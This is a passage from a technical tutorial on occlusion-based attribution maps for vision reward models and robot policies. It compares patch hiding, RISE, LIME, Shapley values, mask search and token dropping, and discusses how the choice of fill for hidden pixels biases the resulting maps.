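Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp, and a photograph shows the glowing lamp and its reflection in a window. A reward model gives 1 if either is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding only one leaves the other visible, so the reward stays at 1. Both therefore get a 0 on the occlusion map, as they would if the model ignored them.

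Suppose the robot has to put a cup on a saucer, and the reward is 1 only if both are visible. Hiding either one lowers the reward to 0, so each gets a 1 on the map. As with the cup and gripper earlier, the changes add up to more than the whole reward.

The opposite test starts with everything hidden and uncovers one region, which changes the reward by $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that nothing is visible. This reverses the results, giving the lamp and the reflection 1 each and the cup and the saucer 0. Hiding a region tests whether the reward depends on it when everything else is visible, while showing it alone tests whether it is enough to raise the reward.

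One more run can tell the two situations apart. Hide both regions together and subtract the two single changes from the joint change:

$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

For the lamp and its reflection, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so they can replace each other. For the cup and saucer, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the score requires both. A result of 0 means the two contributions add up, or a third region can replace both. Testing every pair among 50 regions would take 1,225 extra runs, so testing only pairs that look related is more practical.

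### A soft patch for game frames

A patch doesn't need hard edges. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of a game frame at a time, with the blur fading out towards the edges. For a frame $x$ and a location $(i, j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(x, i, j) = x \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(x) \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A(x)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped mask centered on the location, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The frames are 80 pixels wide, and the standard deviation is 5 pixels for the mask and 3 pixels for the blur. Greydanus and colleagues centered the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs per frame instead of 6,400.

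Their agents had two outputs, a policy and an estimate of the future reward the policy would collect. The score for each output was half its squared change. Squaring removes the sign and makes a change 10 times as large appear 100 times as strong. The same blur can be applied to a reward model, recording the ordinary signed change instead.

One of their results shows how redundancy can complicate a map. As the ball approached in Pong, blurring it hardly affected the agent's policy, and the map centered on the agent's own paddle. But the researchers blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier ones. They explained that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs little information from any single frame. The memory and the current frame can replace each other, like the lamp and its reflection, so the map doesn't show that the ball is irrelevant to the agent.

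In another experiment, they added pixels at the top of the frame that encoded an expert's most likely move, and trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents got random pixels instead. The two groups looked alike when they played, but their maps differed clearly because the first group relied on the added pixels.

### Averages over many masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random combinations of regions instead of one region at a time. Their method has four steps:

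1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, so that hidden areas fade to black, and run the model.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then average the scores for each pixel, giving more weight to masks that left the pixel visible.

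For $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and a pixel $\lambda$, the value on the map is

$$\frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x \odot M_n) \, M_n(\lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. This estimates the average reward when the pixel is visible. The lamp gets 1, because the reward is always 1 when the lamp is visible. An irrelevant part of the wall gets 0.75, because at least one of the two cues is visible in three out of four cases. In the other photograph, the cup gets 0.5 and the background 0.25. A value on a RISE map therefore means little until we compare it with the background, and the difference here is 0.25 for both models.

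The arbitrary constant in a reward can also add noise to the map. Adding 100 to every reward would raise the whole map by 100 if every pixel were visible equally often, but with a limited number of masks, some pixels are visible slightly more often than others. With 4,000 on-or-off masks, visibility typically deviates by about 1.6%, so adding 100 creates noise of about 1.6 reward points, which could hide the real effects. RISE's smooth masks reduce this noise somewhat. A simple remedy is to subtract the average reward of all the masked images before computing the map.

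On image classifiers, RISE outperformed the sliding patch on deletion and insertion scores, which track the output as pixels are removed or restored in the order given by the map. But the comparison was uneven. For one network, Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image for RISE, while their sliding patch, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, needed only 441 runs. At one second per run, 8,000 masks would take more than two hours, though the runs are independent and can be split across many computers. Some RISE maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

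Choosing where to place the masks can also reduce the number of runs. Valois and colleagues sampled positions from the model's gradient and discarded masks that overlapped too much. Redundant cues can have gradients close to zero, so this sampling may skip the same regions that a single patch misses.

#### Fitting a linear model

LIME also hides random combinations of regions, but it summarizes the results with a simple formula. For images, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are small segments of similar color. It switches them on and off at random, runs the model each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the reward from the visible segments. As Covert and colleagues describe it, LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize the weighted squared error of the predictions plus a penalty:

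$$\sum_{S} w_S \big( v(S) - \hat{v}(S) \big)^2 + \text{penalty}(\beta), \qquad \hat{v}(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

Here $\hat{v}(S)$ is the predicted reward when only the segments in $S$ are visible. The weight $w_S$ sets how much each combination counts, and the penalty favors simple formulas. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the map's value for segment $i$. It is in units of reward and is negative if the segment lowers the reward.

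With equal weights and no penalty, LIME gives every cue in both photographs 0.5. But the fitted formula predicts a reward of 1.25 for the complete lamp photograph and 0.75 for the complete cup photograph, when the true reward is 1 for both. A LIME map should therefore come with the error of the fit, since a large error means the regions interact.

LIME's coefficients also depend on how the perturbed images are weighted. If only the complete image and the images with one hidden segment have nonzero weight, the coefficients are exactly the changes in the model's output from hiding one segment at a time. Two LIME maps can therefore disagree just because they use different weights. The choice of segments also affects the map, and Petsiuk and colleagues point out that superpixels may not match the regions the model uses.

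#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the regions are the players and the reward is the payoff. Start with everything hidden, uncover the regions in a random order, and credit each region with the change in reward when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

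where $d$ is the number of regions. The lamp gets a credit of 1 if it appears before its reflection and 0 if it appears after, so its value is 0.5. The cup gets 0 if it appears before the saucer and 1 if it appears after, which also averages to 0.5.

Shapley values always add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, so they can divide a reward into shares. They have the completeness that Sarpong and Commey describe, which single-patch changes lack. However, they give the two photographs identical maps. With two regions, the Shapley value is the average of the hide-one and show-one results, which are 0 and 1 for the lamp, and 1 and 0 for the cup. Both averages are 1/2, so the maps can't distinguish a replaceable cue from a necessary one.

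If the contributions add up, as in the earlier scene with a cup, a gripper and some clutter, Shapley values give exactly the same result as hiding one region at a time, and the extra computation is wasted. An exact calculation for 50 regions needs about $10^{15}$ combinations, so in practice researchers sample. Uncovering 50 regions in 100 random orders takes about 5,000 runs. KernelSHAP, another approximation, fits a weighted linear model much like LIME's.

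With only two players, an exact calculation is cheap. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, treated the image and the text given to a vision-language model as the two players. They measured how far the log-probability of the model's response fell when they masked the image ($D_I$), the text ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). The image's share is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( D_I + D_{IT} - D_T \right)$$

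The formula calculates separate shares for the image and the text because methods that rank image and text tokens together tended to place relevant parts of the image below option letters and punctuation. The same formula would suit a reward model that takes a prompt and an image. Suppose masking the image lowers the reward by 2, masking the prompt lowers it by 1 and masking both lowers it by 2.5. Masking the image lowers the reward by 2 when the prompt is visible and by a further 1.5 when the prompt is already masked, so the image's share is the average, 1.75. The prompt's share is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75.

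### Searching for the smallest mask

Another way to summarize a model's behavior is to pick out one set of regions. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, learned a mask by gradient descent. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value from 0 (fully altered, usually by a blur) to 1 (unchanged), and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the resulting image. In what they call the deletion game, the goal is a small blurred area that greatly lowers the score $f$:

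$$\min_m \; \lambda \, \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term is the size of the blurred area, and $\lambda$ sets how much size counts against the score. The preservation game looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \, \lVert m \rVert_1 - f(\Phi(x; m))$$

A deletion mask for the lamp photograph has to cover both the lamp and its reflection. For the cup and saucer, covering either one is enough, so the mask covers the smaller. A preservation mask keeps either the lamp or its reflection, but both the cup and the saucer.

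A plain search of this kind often finds patterns that confuse the network instead of regions that matter. In one example, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp shapes to the sky instead of removing the pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learned a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged it, penalized abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step. They started from a centered blurred circle large enough to remove 99% of the difference between the scores of the original and the fully blurred image. This start also helps when two cues can replace each other, because slightly blurring a complete image may then have no effect on the score, which leaves gradient descent with no gradient to follow.

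Each mask took 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so this method requires access to the model's gradients. For a photograph labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask unexpectedly covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Training photographs with this label seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The method did poorly on very small objects because the penalties favor larger, smoother masks, which is a serious limitation for game frames.

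The mask search needs two further changes for reward models. Unlike a probability, which can't fall below 0, a reward may have no lower limit, so the search can keep finding stranger masks that lower it further. Also, $\lambda$ converts area into units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by 10 changes the best mask unless $\lambda$ changes too.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids both problems. It fixes the visible area, finds the mask of that size that gives the highest output, and then looks for the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen level. For a preference model, the natural level is the reward of the other image, so the search finds the smallest part of image A that still gets a higher reward than image B. A deletion version would find the smallest part whose removal drops A's reward below B's.

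Here are the results of each summary for the two photographs:

| Summary | Lamp and reflection (either is enough) | Cup and saucer (both needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one region | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Show one region | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| RISE | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest deletion mask | covers both | covers one |
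| Smallest preservation mask | keeps one | keeps both |

Hiding one region tests whether a reward would drop if a cue were lost, for example when a robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the lamp. Shapley values show how much of the reward to credit to each region. If the concern is that a policy could earn reward by faking a spurious cue, showing regions alone or learning a preservation mask is more informative. A robot that could produce the reflection without switching on the lamp would get the full reward, and the hide-one map would not reveal this because the reflection has a value of 0. The drawback of showing regions alone or using a preservation mask is that an image with almost everything hidden looks nothing like the model's training images, so its reward may be unreliable.

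### Masks that follow objects and motion

A square patch often covers parts of several objects. A segmentation model, which divides an image into objects, can supply masks that follow each object's outline more closely. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, used one to find an average of seven objects per image in a set of visual questions. They replaced one object at a time with generated content and measured how much less often a vision-language model answered correctly. They selected the most influential object and repeated the search until replacing any remaining object no longer lowered the model's confidence. They ran this search with two different models and kept only the regions selected with both.

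Testing seven objects takes far fewer runs than testing 169 patch positions, and the result refers to whole objects instead of squares. But the search can miss redundant evidence. If a lamp and its reflection both support an answer, removing either one alone has no effect, so the search stops before selecting anything. Jojic and colleagues found regions that passed their tests for 2,019 of their initial 5,000 examples. Redundancy may explain some of the remaining cases, but so could disagreement between the two models.

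Object masks also depend on the segmentation model. *Less is More* (2025) reports that dividing images into meaningful segments improved its region rankings, but that some segments were too large and included areas that harmed the result. The mask's outline can also reveal the hidden object, since a flat grey patch in the shape of a cup still looks like a cup.

In a video, the mask has to move. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, used optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next:

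1. Place a regular grid of points on the first frame and center a rectangle on each.
2. Move each point to the next frame according to the optical flow, and move its rectangle with it.
3. Stop following a point if it leaves the picture.
4. Join each rectangle's path with the paths that move most similarly, so that one mask can cover a whole person or object.
5. Hide everything under the joined mask throughout the video, and run the model.

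The method measures how similarly two points move by listing each point's frame-to-frame movements as one long vector and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This is useful for a walking person but causes problems in robot videos. Once a gripper has picked up a cup, the two move together, so the method may join them into one mask, and occluding that mask can't show whether the reward depends on the gripper or the cup. Most of the scene also stays still when the camera is fixed. The cosine is undefined for a point that doesn't move, and for one that barely moves it mostly reflects errors in the optical flow. A segmentation model that tracks named objects would suit such videos better.

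Each mask requires a run on the whole video, so Uchiyama and colleagues also proposed a shortcut. It estimates every change from a single forward and backward pass:

$$r(x + \delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla r(x)^\top \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the pixels. This assumes that the change is small, which is doubtful for a mask that covers an object in every frame. The estimate is also linear, so the predicted effect of hiding two separate regions is always the sum of the two single effects. It therefore can't detect that two cues replace or need each other.

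### Region search in vision-language models

Recent methods for vision-language models combine several of these ideas. They divide the image into regions and rank them one by one, so that the first few regions are enough to recover the model's output and removing them destroys it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, call their version EAGLE. With $v(S)$ as the probability of the model's original answer, EAGLE adds, at each step, the region that most increases

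$$F(S) = v(S) + \big( 1 - v(D \setminus S) \big)$$

The first term is high if the selected regions are enough for the answer, and the second is high if the model can't give the answer without them. For the lamp and its reflection, the first region selected adds 1 because it is enough by itself, and the other adds 1 because hiding both removes the reward. The cup and saucer also add 1 each, but here the first region selected does so because hiding it removes the reward, and the other because the two together are enough. The search therefore finds redundant cues that the sliding patch misses, but like Shapley values, it does not distinguish them from cues that the model needs together.

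The search can fail when a reward requires three cues together. The first cue adds 1, the second adds 0 and the third adds 1, so after the first step the remaining cues look no better than the background. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the general problem in *PhaseWin*. The usual guarantee for choosing the best item at each step requires the objective to be submodular, meaning that an item's gain never grows as the selected set gets larger. They proved that this objective is submodular only in trivial cases, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Still, real models respond more gradually than this example, and the search does well in practice.

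The search takes a lot of computation because it tests every remaining region again at each step. Ranking $n$ regions requires testing $(n^2 + n)/2$ sets, or 2,080 sets for the 64 regions that EAGLE used. On image captions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the search took 436 seconds per image, compared with 22 and 63 seconds for two gradient-based methods. But it used much less memory, 18 gigabytes compared with 47 and 97, and its rankings scored better on both insertion and deletion.

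EAGLE can also find regions that cause a mistake. In one photograph, the model failed to recognize a spoon partly covered by a fork. Removing the head of the fork corrected the answer. In a reward model, the equivalent would be a region that wrongly lowers the reward.

PhaseWin reduces the number of model runs by testing fewer candidates. It scans all the remaining regions, accepts the best one, and compares the others with it by gain. It then discards the very weak regions, postpones the middling ones, and retests only the most promising before the next full scan. On a version of CLIP, which, like PickScore, compares an image vector with a text vector, it needed an average of 872 runs for 50 regions, compared with 1,736 for the full search. PhaseWin's count is still about five times what a map with 169 patches needs. Its insertion score was 0.799, against 0.824 for the full search and 0.636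 for RISE with 5,000 runs. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also treats the number of model runs as the main constraint, since the model may have to encode an image and generate a whole answer for each mask.

None of these three region-ranking or object-search studies tested a reward model. Chen and colleagues tested captioning, visual questions and false claims about objects. Gu and colleagues tested classification, object detection, locating described objects, and captioning. Jojic and colleagues worked on visual questions. Adapting the ranking methods to reward models would be fairly simple and would involve replacing the probability with the reward and ranking regions by $v(S) - v(D \setminus S)$, which cancels any arbitrary constant in the reward. TOPReward almost fits these methods already, because it scores a robot video by the log-probability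 of the answer "True".

Gu and colleagues proved that their faster search stays close to the best ranking under several conditions, one of which is that adding a region never lowers the objective. A reward model would break this condition whenever clutter lowers the reward. The search can still place the cluttered region near the end of the ranking, but the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be close to the best one.

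## What should replace the hidden pixels?

Every occlusion map assumes that covering a region affects the model in the same way as removing it. But most networks need a value at every pixel, and the model may react to whatever values the experimenter puts there. A black square can look like an object, a blur leaves part of the original visible, and generated content may include the thing it was supposed to hide.

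No fill is neutral for every model and every image. The safest approach is to compute the map with at least two fills that fail in different ways, and to measure the effect of the fill alone by putting the same patch where it hides nothing important.

### Lost content and inserted fill

Suppose we could really remove patch $P$ from the image, and write $r_{\text{absent}}$ for the reward the model would then give. The signed change splits into two parts:

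$$r(x) - r(x_{\setminus P}) = \underbrace{r(x) - r_{\text{absent}}}_{\text{lost content}} + \underbrace{r_{\text{absent}} - r(x_{\setminus P})}_{\text{inserted fill}}$$

The map shows the combined effect of removing the original content and adding the replacement, but we want to know only the effect of the removal. Suppose a cup adds 3 to a robot's reward. If the black square covering it also lowers the reward by 1, the map gives the cup a 4. If the square instead looks like the robot's gripper and raises the reward by 1, the map gives the cup a 2.

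*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) calls the error from the inserted fill "missingness bias". This bias is hard to measure because $r_{\text{absent}}$ is usually undefined. A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it has no output for an image with a hole. One can only estimate the bias indirectly, for example by changing the fill and checking whether the map changes.

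### Flat colors

Black and grey are the simplest fills, but neither changes the image much where it is already that color. A black patch over a black cup gives the cup a value near zero, even if the whole reward depends on it. On a white table, the same patch adds a dark shape with four straight edges, which may itself change the reward.

The image's average color usually stands out less than black, but it has the same two problems. It also varies with the image. In a photograph that is mostly blue sky, the average is bluish, so the patch is hard to see against the sky and obvious elsewhere. In a video, using a separate average for each frame makes the patch flicker, so one average for the whole clip is better.

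Many games have a plain background, so painting over a ball in the background color leaves a frame that could occur in normal play. This is probably the closest a fill comes to showing that nothing is there. But empty space can also be a sign of progress in a game. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Covering some bricks with the background color produces a frame in which the player has already destroyed them, so the reward may go up. That change reflects how the model scores a broken wall, not how it would score a partly hidden one.

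### Blur and noise

A blur keeps the colors and rough shapes of the original. If a reward depends on the red brake light on a dashboard, blurring the light leaves a red smudge, and the reward may hardly change. A low value on a map made by blurring therefore means that the reward doesn't depend on the region's fine detail, though it may still depend on the region's color or position.

How much a blur removes depends on the size of the object. The 3-pixel blur that Greydanus and colleagues used on game frames nearly erases a ball a few pixels wide, but not a large object. Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs with a 10-pixel blur and could still roughly tell what they showed. This blur caused less missingness bias in an image classifier than flat colors did, but didn't eliminate it.

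Random noise gives every pixel its own color, which destroys color and shape. It also adds a fine speckle that real photographs rarely contain. Jain and colleagues got much the same results with noise as with black patches. Two runs on the same patch can give different values because the noise changes with each draw, so a map made with noise should average several draws.

Flat colors and noise both create sharp edges. Fading the patch out towards its border, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their blur, avoids these edges but leaves the image pixels near the border partly visible.

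### Generated content

A generative model can fill the patch with something that fits the rest of the picture, such as more table where the cup was. A good fill leaves no visible square, so it is less likely to affect the tested model's output by itself. But the generator may put the object back. If there is a saucer and a teaspoon next to the patch, it may generate another cup.

One solution is to generate many possible contents and average the rewards. Write $x_V$ for the visible part of the image and $Z$ for the new content of the patch. The signed change becomes

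$$\Delta_P = r(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x_V, Z) \mid x_V \,\big], \qquad Z \sim p(x_P \mid x_V)$$

where $p(x_P \mid x_V)$ is the distribution of contents that could plausibly appear in the patch given everything around it. The second term is a conditional expectation, the average reward over those contents. In practice, one draws perhaps 10 samples from the generator and takes their mean.

Filling the hidden region with a generator's samples changes what the map measures. Suppose the cup adds 3 to the reward, and the generator paints a cup in 80% of samples and a bare table in the rest. Hiding the cup then lowers the average reward by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. In a different scene where only 10% of samples contain a cup, hiding the same cup lowers it by 2.7. The reward depends on the cup equally in both scenes, but the surroundings make the cup easier to predict in the first. Similarly, even if a reward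 model uses only the lamp and not its reflection, the lamp gets a low value because a generator given a glowing reflection will tend to paint a glowing lamp.

One could instead have the generator paint an empty table. This gives a clear comparison between scenes with and without a cup, but it tests the effect of removing the cup rather than of hiding whether there is one.

Averaging also takes a lot of computation. A map with 169 patches and 10 samples per patch requires 1,690 generated images and 1,690 runs of the reward model. If the sample rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10 still has a standard error of about 0.3. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that such methods are often complex and can introduce their own artifacts.

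### What the software does by default

Someone who runs a library without choosing a fill still gets one, and which one depends on the library:

| Library | Default fill |
|---|---|
| Captum | Zero |
| Xplique | Zero, though the example in its documentation uses 0.5 |
| MONAI, current version | A gradual fade to zero at the center of the patch |
| MONAI, older version | The average of the image |
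| MathWorks | The average of each color channel of the image |

In MONAI, a medical imaging library, the current default is called "gaussian". It multiplies the pixels by a smooth mask that reaches zero in the middle of the patch, rather than blurring them.

Setting hidden pixels to zero doesn't always make them black. Many models receive images with the average color of the training data subtracted, so zero is that average color, often a dull grey. If a model's inputs run from −1 to 1, zero is a medium grey. The same line of code can therefore produce different fills for two reward models. Converting a covered input back into a picture shows the actual fill, and is worth doing before computing the whole map.

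MathWorks and MONAI also compute the average differently. MathWorks computes one for each color channel, so the patch takes on the image's overall tint. MONAI's image-average option uses a single number for all channels, which gives a neutral grey if the channels share the same scale.

MONAI also converts a reward model's outputs into probabilities unless the user sets "activate" to false. If the input is a color image and the model has only one output, MONAI applies a softmax to that single number. The result is always 1, so the map is blank.

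### How much the choice of fill can change a map

Before Jain and colleagues, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied a similar choice in gradient methods for image classifiers. One of these methods, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for missing content. It gives pixel $i$ the value

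$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial r\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, which is another form of the black cup problem. The article argues that each baseline involves its own assumptions about what "missing" means, and Jain and colleagues cite its finding that the maps are quite sensitive to the baseline's color.

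Jain and colleagues then measured the problem for methods that hide regions. They compared two image classifiers of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. They removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 photographs, in random order or starting with the most or least salient squares. They painted the squares black for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding input units for the transformer, a method called token dropping.

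With half of each image blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the photographs. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient squares were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares caused the changes, not the lost content. By the time a quarter of the image was blacked out, its new predictions had little relation to the original ones. The transformer's predictions stayed the same for much longer, and when they changed, it was usually to a related class.

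To test the effect on explanations, they ran LIME, which hides random combinations of regions, with eight fill colors, one for each combination of red, green and blue at zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colors, they measured how much the most important regions overlapped. For the ResNet, the overlap was almost as low as for randomly generated explanations, so changing the fill color changed the explanation nearly completely.

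The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because token dropping uses no color, so there was nothing to vary. This agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right. A more informative test was to remove the regions that an explanation ranked highest and check how soon the model's answer changed. For the ResNet, removing regions in a random order changed the answer about as fast as following its own LIME rankings. For the transformer, the answer changed fastest with its own rankings, followed by those of an identical network trained from a different random start.

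Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the squares missing from each training image. This largely fixed the ResNet, and its own explanations now beat random ones. The transformer hardly changed. But retraining produces a new network, which may not rely on the same regions as the original.

These results don't carry over directly to a sliding patch. A 16×16-pixel patch covers 1/196 of a 224×224-pixel image, while LIME hides about half of the image at a time. Sridhar and colleagues report that missingness bias is strongly correlated with the share of the input that is missing. RISE, which also hides about half of the image, should therefore be more prone to this bias than a sliding patch. However, hiding one small region usually changes the output only slightly, so even a small bias can distort the map.

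#### Later work on classifiers

The 2022 experiments used networks with about 25 million parameters, far smaller than current reward models, and most vision-language models now process images with transformers. Using a transformer helps but isn't enough by itself. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer was much less biased than the ResNet when patches were blacked out, but more biased than when the masked tokens were dropped. Sridhar and colleagues trained a larger transformer on brain scans and found that its prediction could change from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumor visible.

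They also proposed a cheaper correction than retraining, called MCal. It leaves the classifier alone and fits a linear adjustment to its output scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

MCal chooses the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that the adjusted scores for a masked image predict the class the model gave the complete image. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate adjustment for each fraction of the image that is hidden. Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture did. Replacing hidden content with averages or similar values gave inconsistent results.

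MCal would do much less for a reward model with a single output, because its adjustment of the reward $r$ would reduce to $a \cdot r + b$, with scalar $a$ and $b$. Every patch of the same size would get the same adjustment, so the regions would stay in the same order on the map as long as $a$ is positive. MCal could remove the average effect of the fill, but not the distortion from a fill that does more damage in some places than in others. It would also treat some of the real loss of content as bias, because it is fitted to make the masked image's reward match the original's.

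### The same robot with three fills

A recent study of robots shows how much the fill can matter outside image classification. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, tested policies that take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. These are policies and not reward models, so the results are success rates, not changes in reward. The researchers hid the whole robot in the camera images by painting it in a background color, painting it black, or turning it into a coarse mosaic. The table gives average success over ten long simulated tasks, in percent:

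| Policy | Nothing hidden | Background color | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 3.4 | 30.2 | 39.2 |
| OpenVLA | 54.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 84.4 |
| X-VLA | 96.0 | 43.3 | 83.4 | 96.2 |

If we covered the robot with a mosaic, we would conclude that X-VLA doesn't need to see it, but covering it with the background color cuts X-VLA's success rate by more than half. OpenVLA is the only model for which every fill leads to the same conclusion.

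On another set of tasks, which focus on recognizing objects, hiding just the gripper gave even more contradictory results for π0.5. It succeeded 95.6% of the time with nothing hidden, 97.4% with a black gripper, 79.4% with a mosaic, and 3.2% with the background color. Black was also less harmful than the mosaic on these tasks when the whole robot was hidden (93.6% against 74.6%). But black was more harmful on the ten long tasks in the table, so a ranking of these two fills from one set of tasks may not hold on another.

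Shi and colleagues point out that the fills remove different information. Their masks follow the robot's outline, so a policy may be able to infer the arm's position from the black silhouette. The mosaic also keeps the rough geometry, while the background color removes most of the outline. The differences are therefore not all due to missingness bias. The success rates can't show whether the background color is the most valid test because it hides the most, or the most disruptive because the policy has never been in a scene without a robot.

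The gaps may also be larger than they would be for a reward model. A policy acts on one masked image after another, so an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt. Errors can't build up this way in a reward model that scores a single image. But a robot reward model also needs to know where the gripper is, and a mask shaped like the gripper could leak that information to it too. A square patch larger than the gripper hides its outline, but also covers some of the surroundings.

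### Removing the region without a fill

Token dropping removes the need to choose a fill. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes its content and position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so one can delete the hidden region's tokens and run the model on the rest, which keep their original positions. When the region cut through a square, Jain and colleagues dropped the whole token, which hid slightly more of the image than intended.

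Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned this into an occlusion map. They deleted each of the 196 tokens in turn and recorded the signed change in the probability of the correct class. Then they divided the average change for tokens outside a box around the object by the average for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means the background mattered more than the object. Transformers with the same architecture but different training relied on the background to very different degrees.

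The same ratio would need care with a reward model because it can become huge or negative when the average inside the box is close to zero. This can happen if a cup raises the reward and something else inside the box lowers it.

Deleting a token may itself affect the output of a transformer trained only on complete images. Jain and colleagues showed that this effect is small for the classifiers they tested, since the models' answers stayed stable as they removed more and more tokens. Kang and colleagues go a little too far, though, in arguing that deletion keeps the input within the range the model naturally handles.

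No published study appears to have tested token dropping on a vision reward model. The closest work, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), studies reward models that grade steps of reasoning. It defines a token's influence as the change in reward when a token with no meaning replaces it. Computing this exactly takes one run per token, so the paper uses a linear estimate from the gradient, similar to the shortcut Uchiyama and colleagues proposed for video masks. Because the method replaces tokens instead of removing them, it assumes that the replacement means nothing to the reward model, as occlusion with a grey square does.

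Token dropping can't work on Brown and colleagues' game model, which is convolutional, but it could work on a vision-language model that processes the image with a transformer. The tokens have to be deleted before the first layer that lets them exchange information. Many of these models process the image separately before passing the resulting tokens to the language part, and deleting a token after the image has been processed may leave traces of the hidden region in its neighbors. Some models also merge neighboring squares, so one has to remove whole groups at once.

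A simple first test would be to drop tokens from areas that shouldn't matter, such as a blank wall behind a robot, in a few hundred images. If the rewards hardly change, the missing tokens are probably harmless for that model. If the rewards change a lot, either token dropping has its own missingness bias or the reward depends on those areas.

### When the fill is itself a flaw

A grey square makes a picture worse, so a good reward model for image quality should lower the picture's score. The fill then has a large effect even if the model works perfectly. By contrast, when a grey square changes a classifier's answer from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", the classifier has made a mistake.

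Blur and noise don't solve this because they are flaws too. Generated content may not be visibly flawed, but it can be better or worse than what it replaces. If the generator replaces a slightly deformed hand with a better one, the reward rises and the original hand gets a negative score. That score is correct for this particular hand, but it doesn't measure how much hands in general contribute to the reward.

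Retraining on masked images, which helped the ResNet, would be a mistake here. It would train the quality model not to lower its scores for grey squares, so an image generator trained on the new rewards would be penalized less for producing them.

A control patch is a better solution. Put the same square, with the same fill, where there is little to lose, and subtract that change from the one you want to explain. Suppose we want to know how much a face adds to a portrait's reward. Here is an invented example:

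| Region hidden by a grey square | Fall in reward |
|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 |
| Blank sky | 0.6 |
| Difference | 0.3 |

Covering the face lowers the reward by 0.9, but the control, a square of the same size that covers only sky, lowers it by 0.6, so we can attribute only 0.3 to the face. Without the control, we would have attributed all 0.9 to it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.9 means that people would prefer the original picture 71% of the time, and a gap of 0.3 means 57%. The 0.3 is also the gap between the two covered pictures. Each has one grey square, so this compares a damaged picture that shows the face with one that doesn't.

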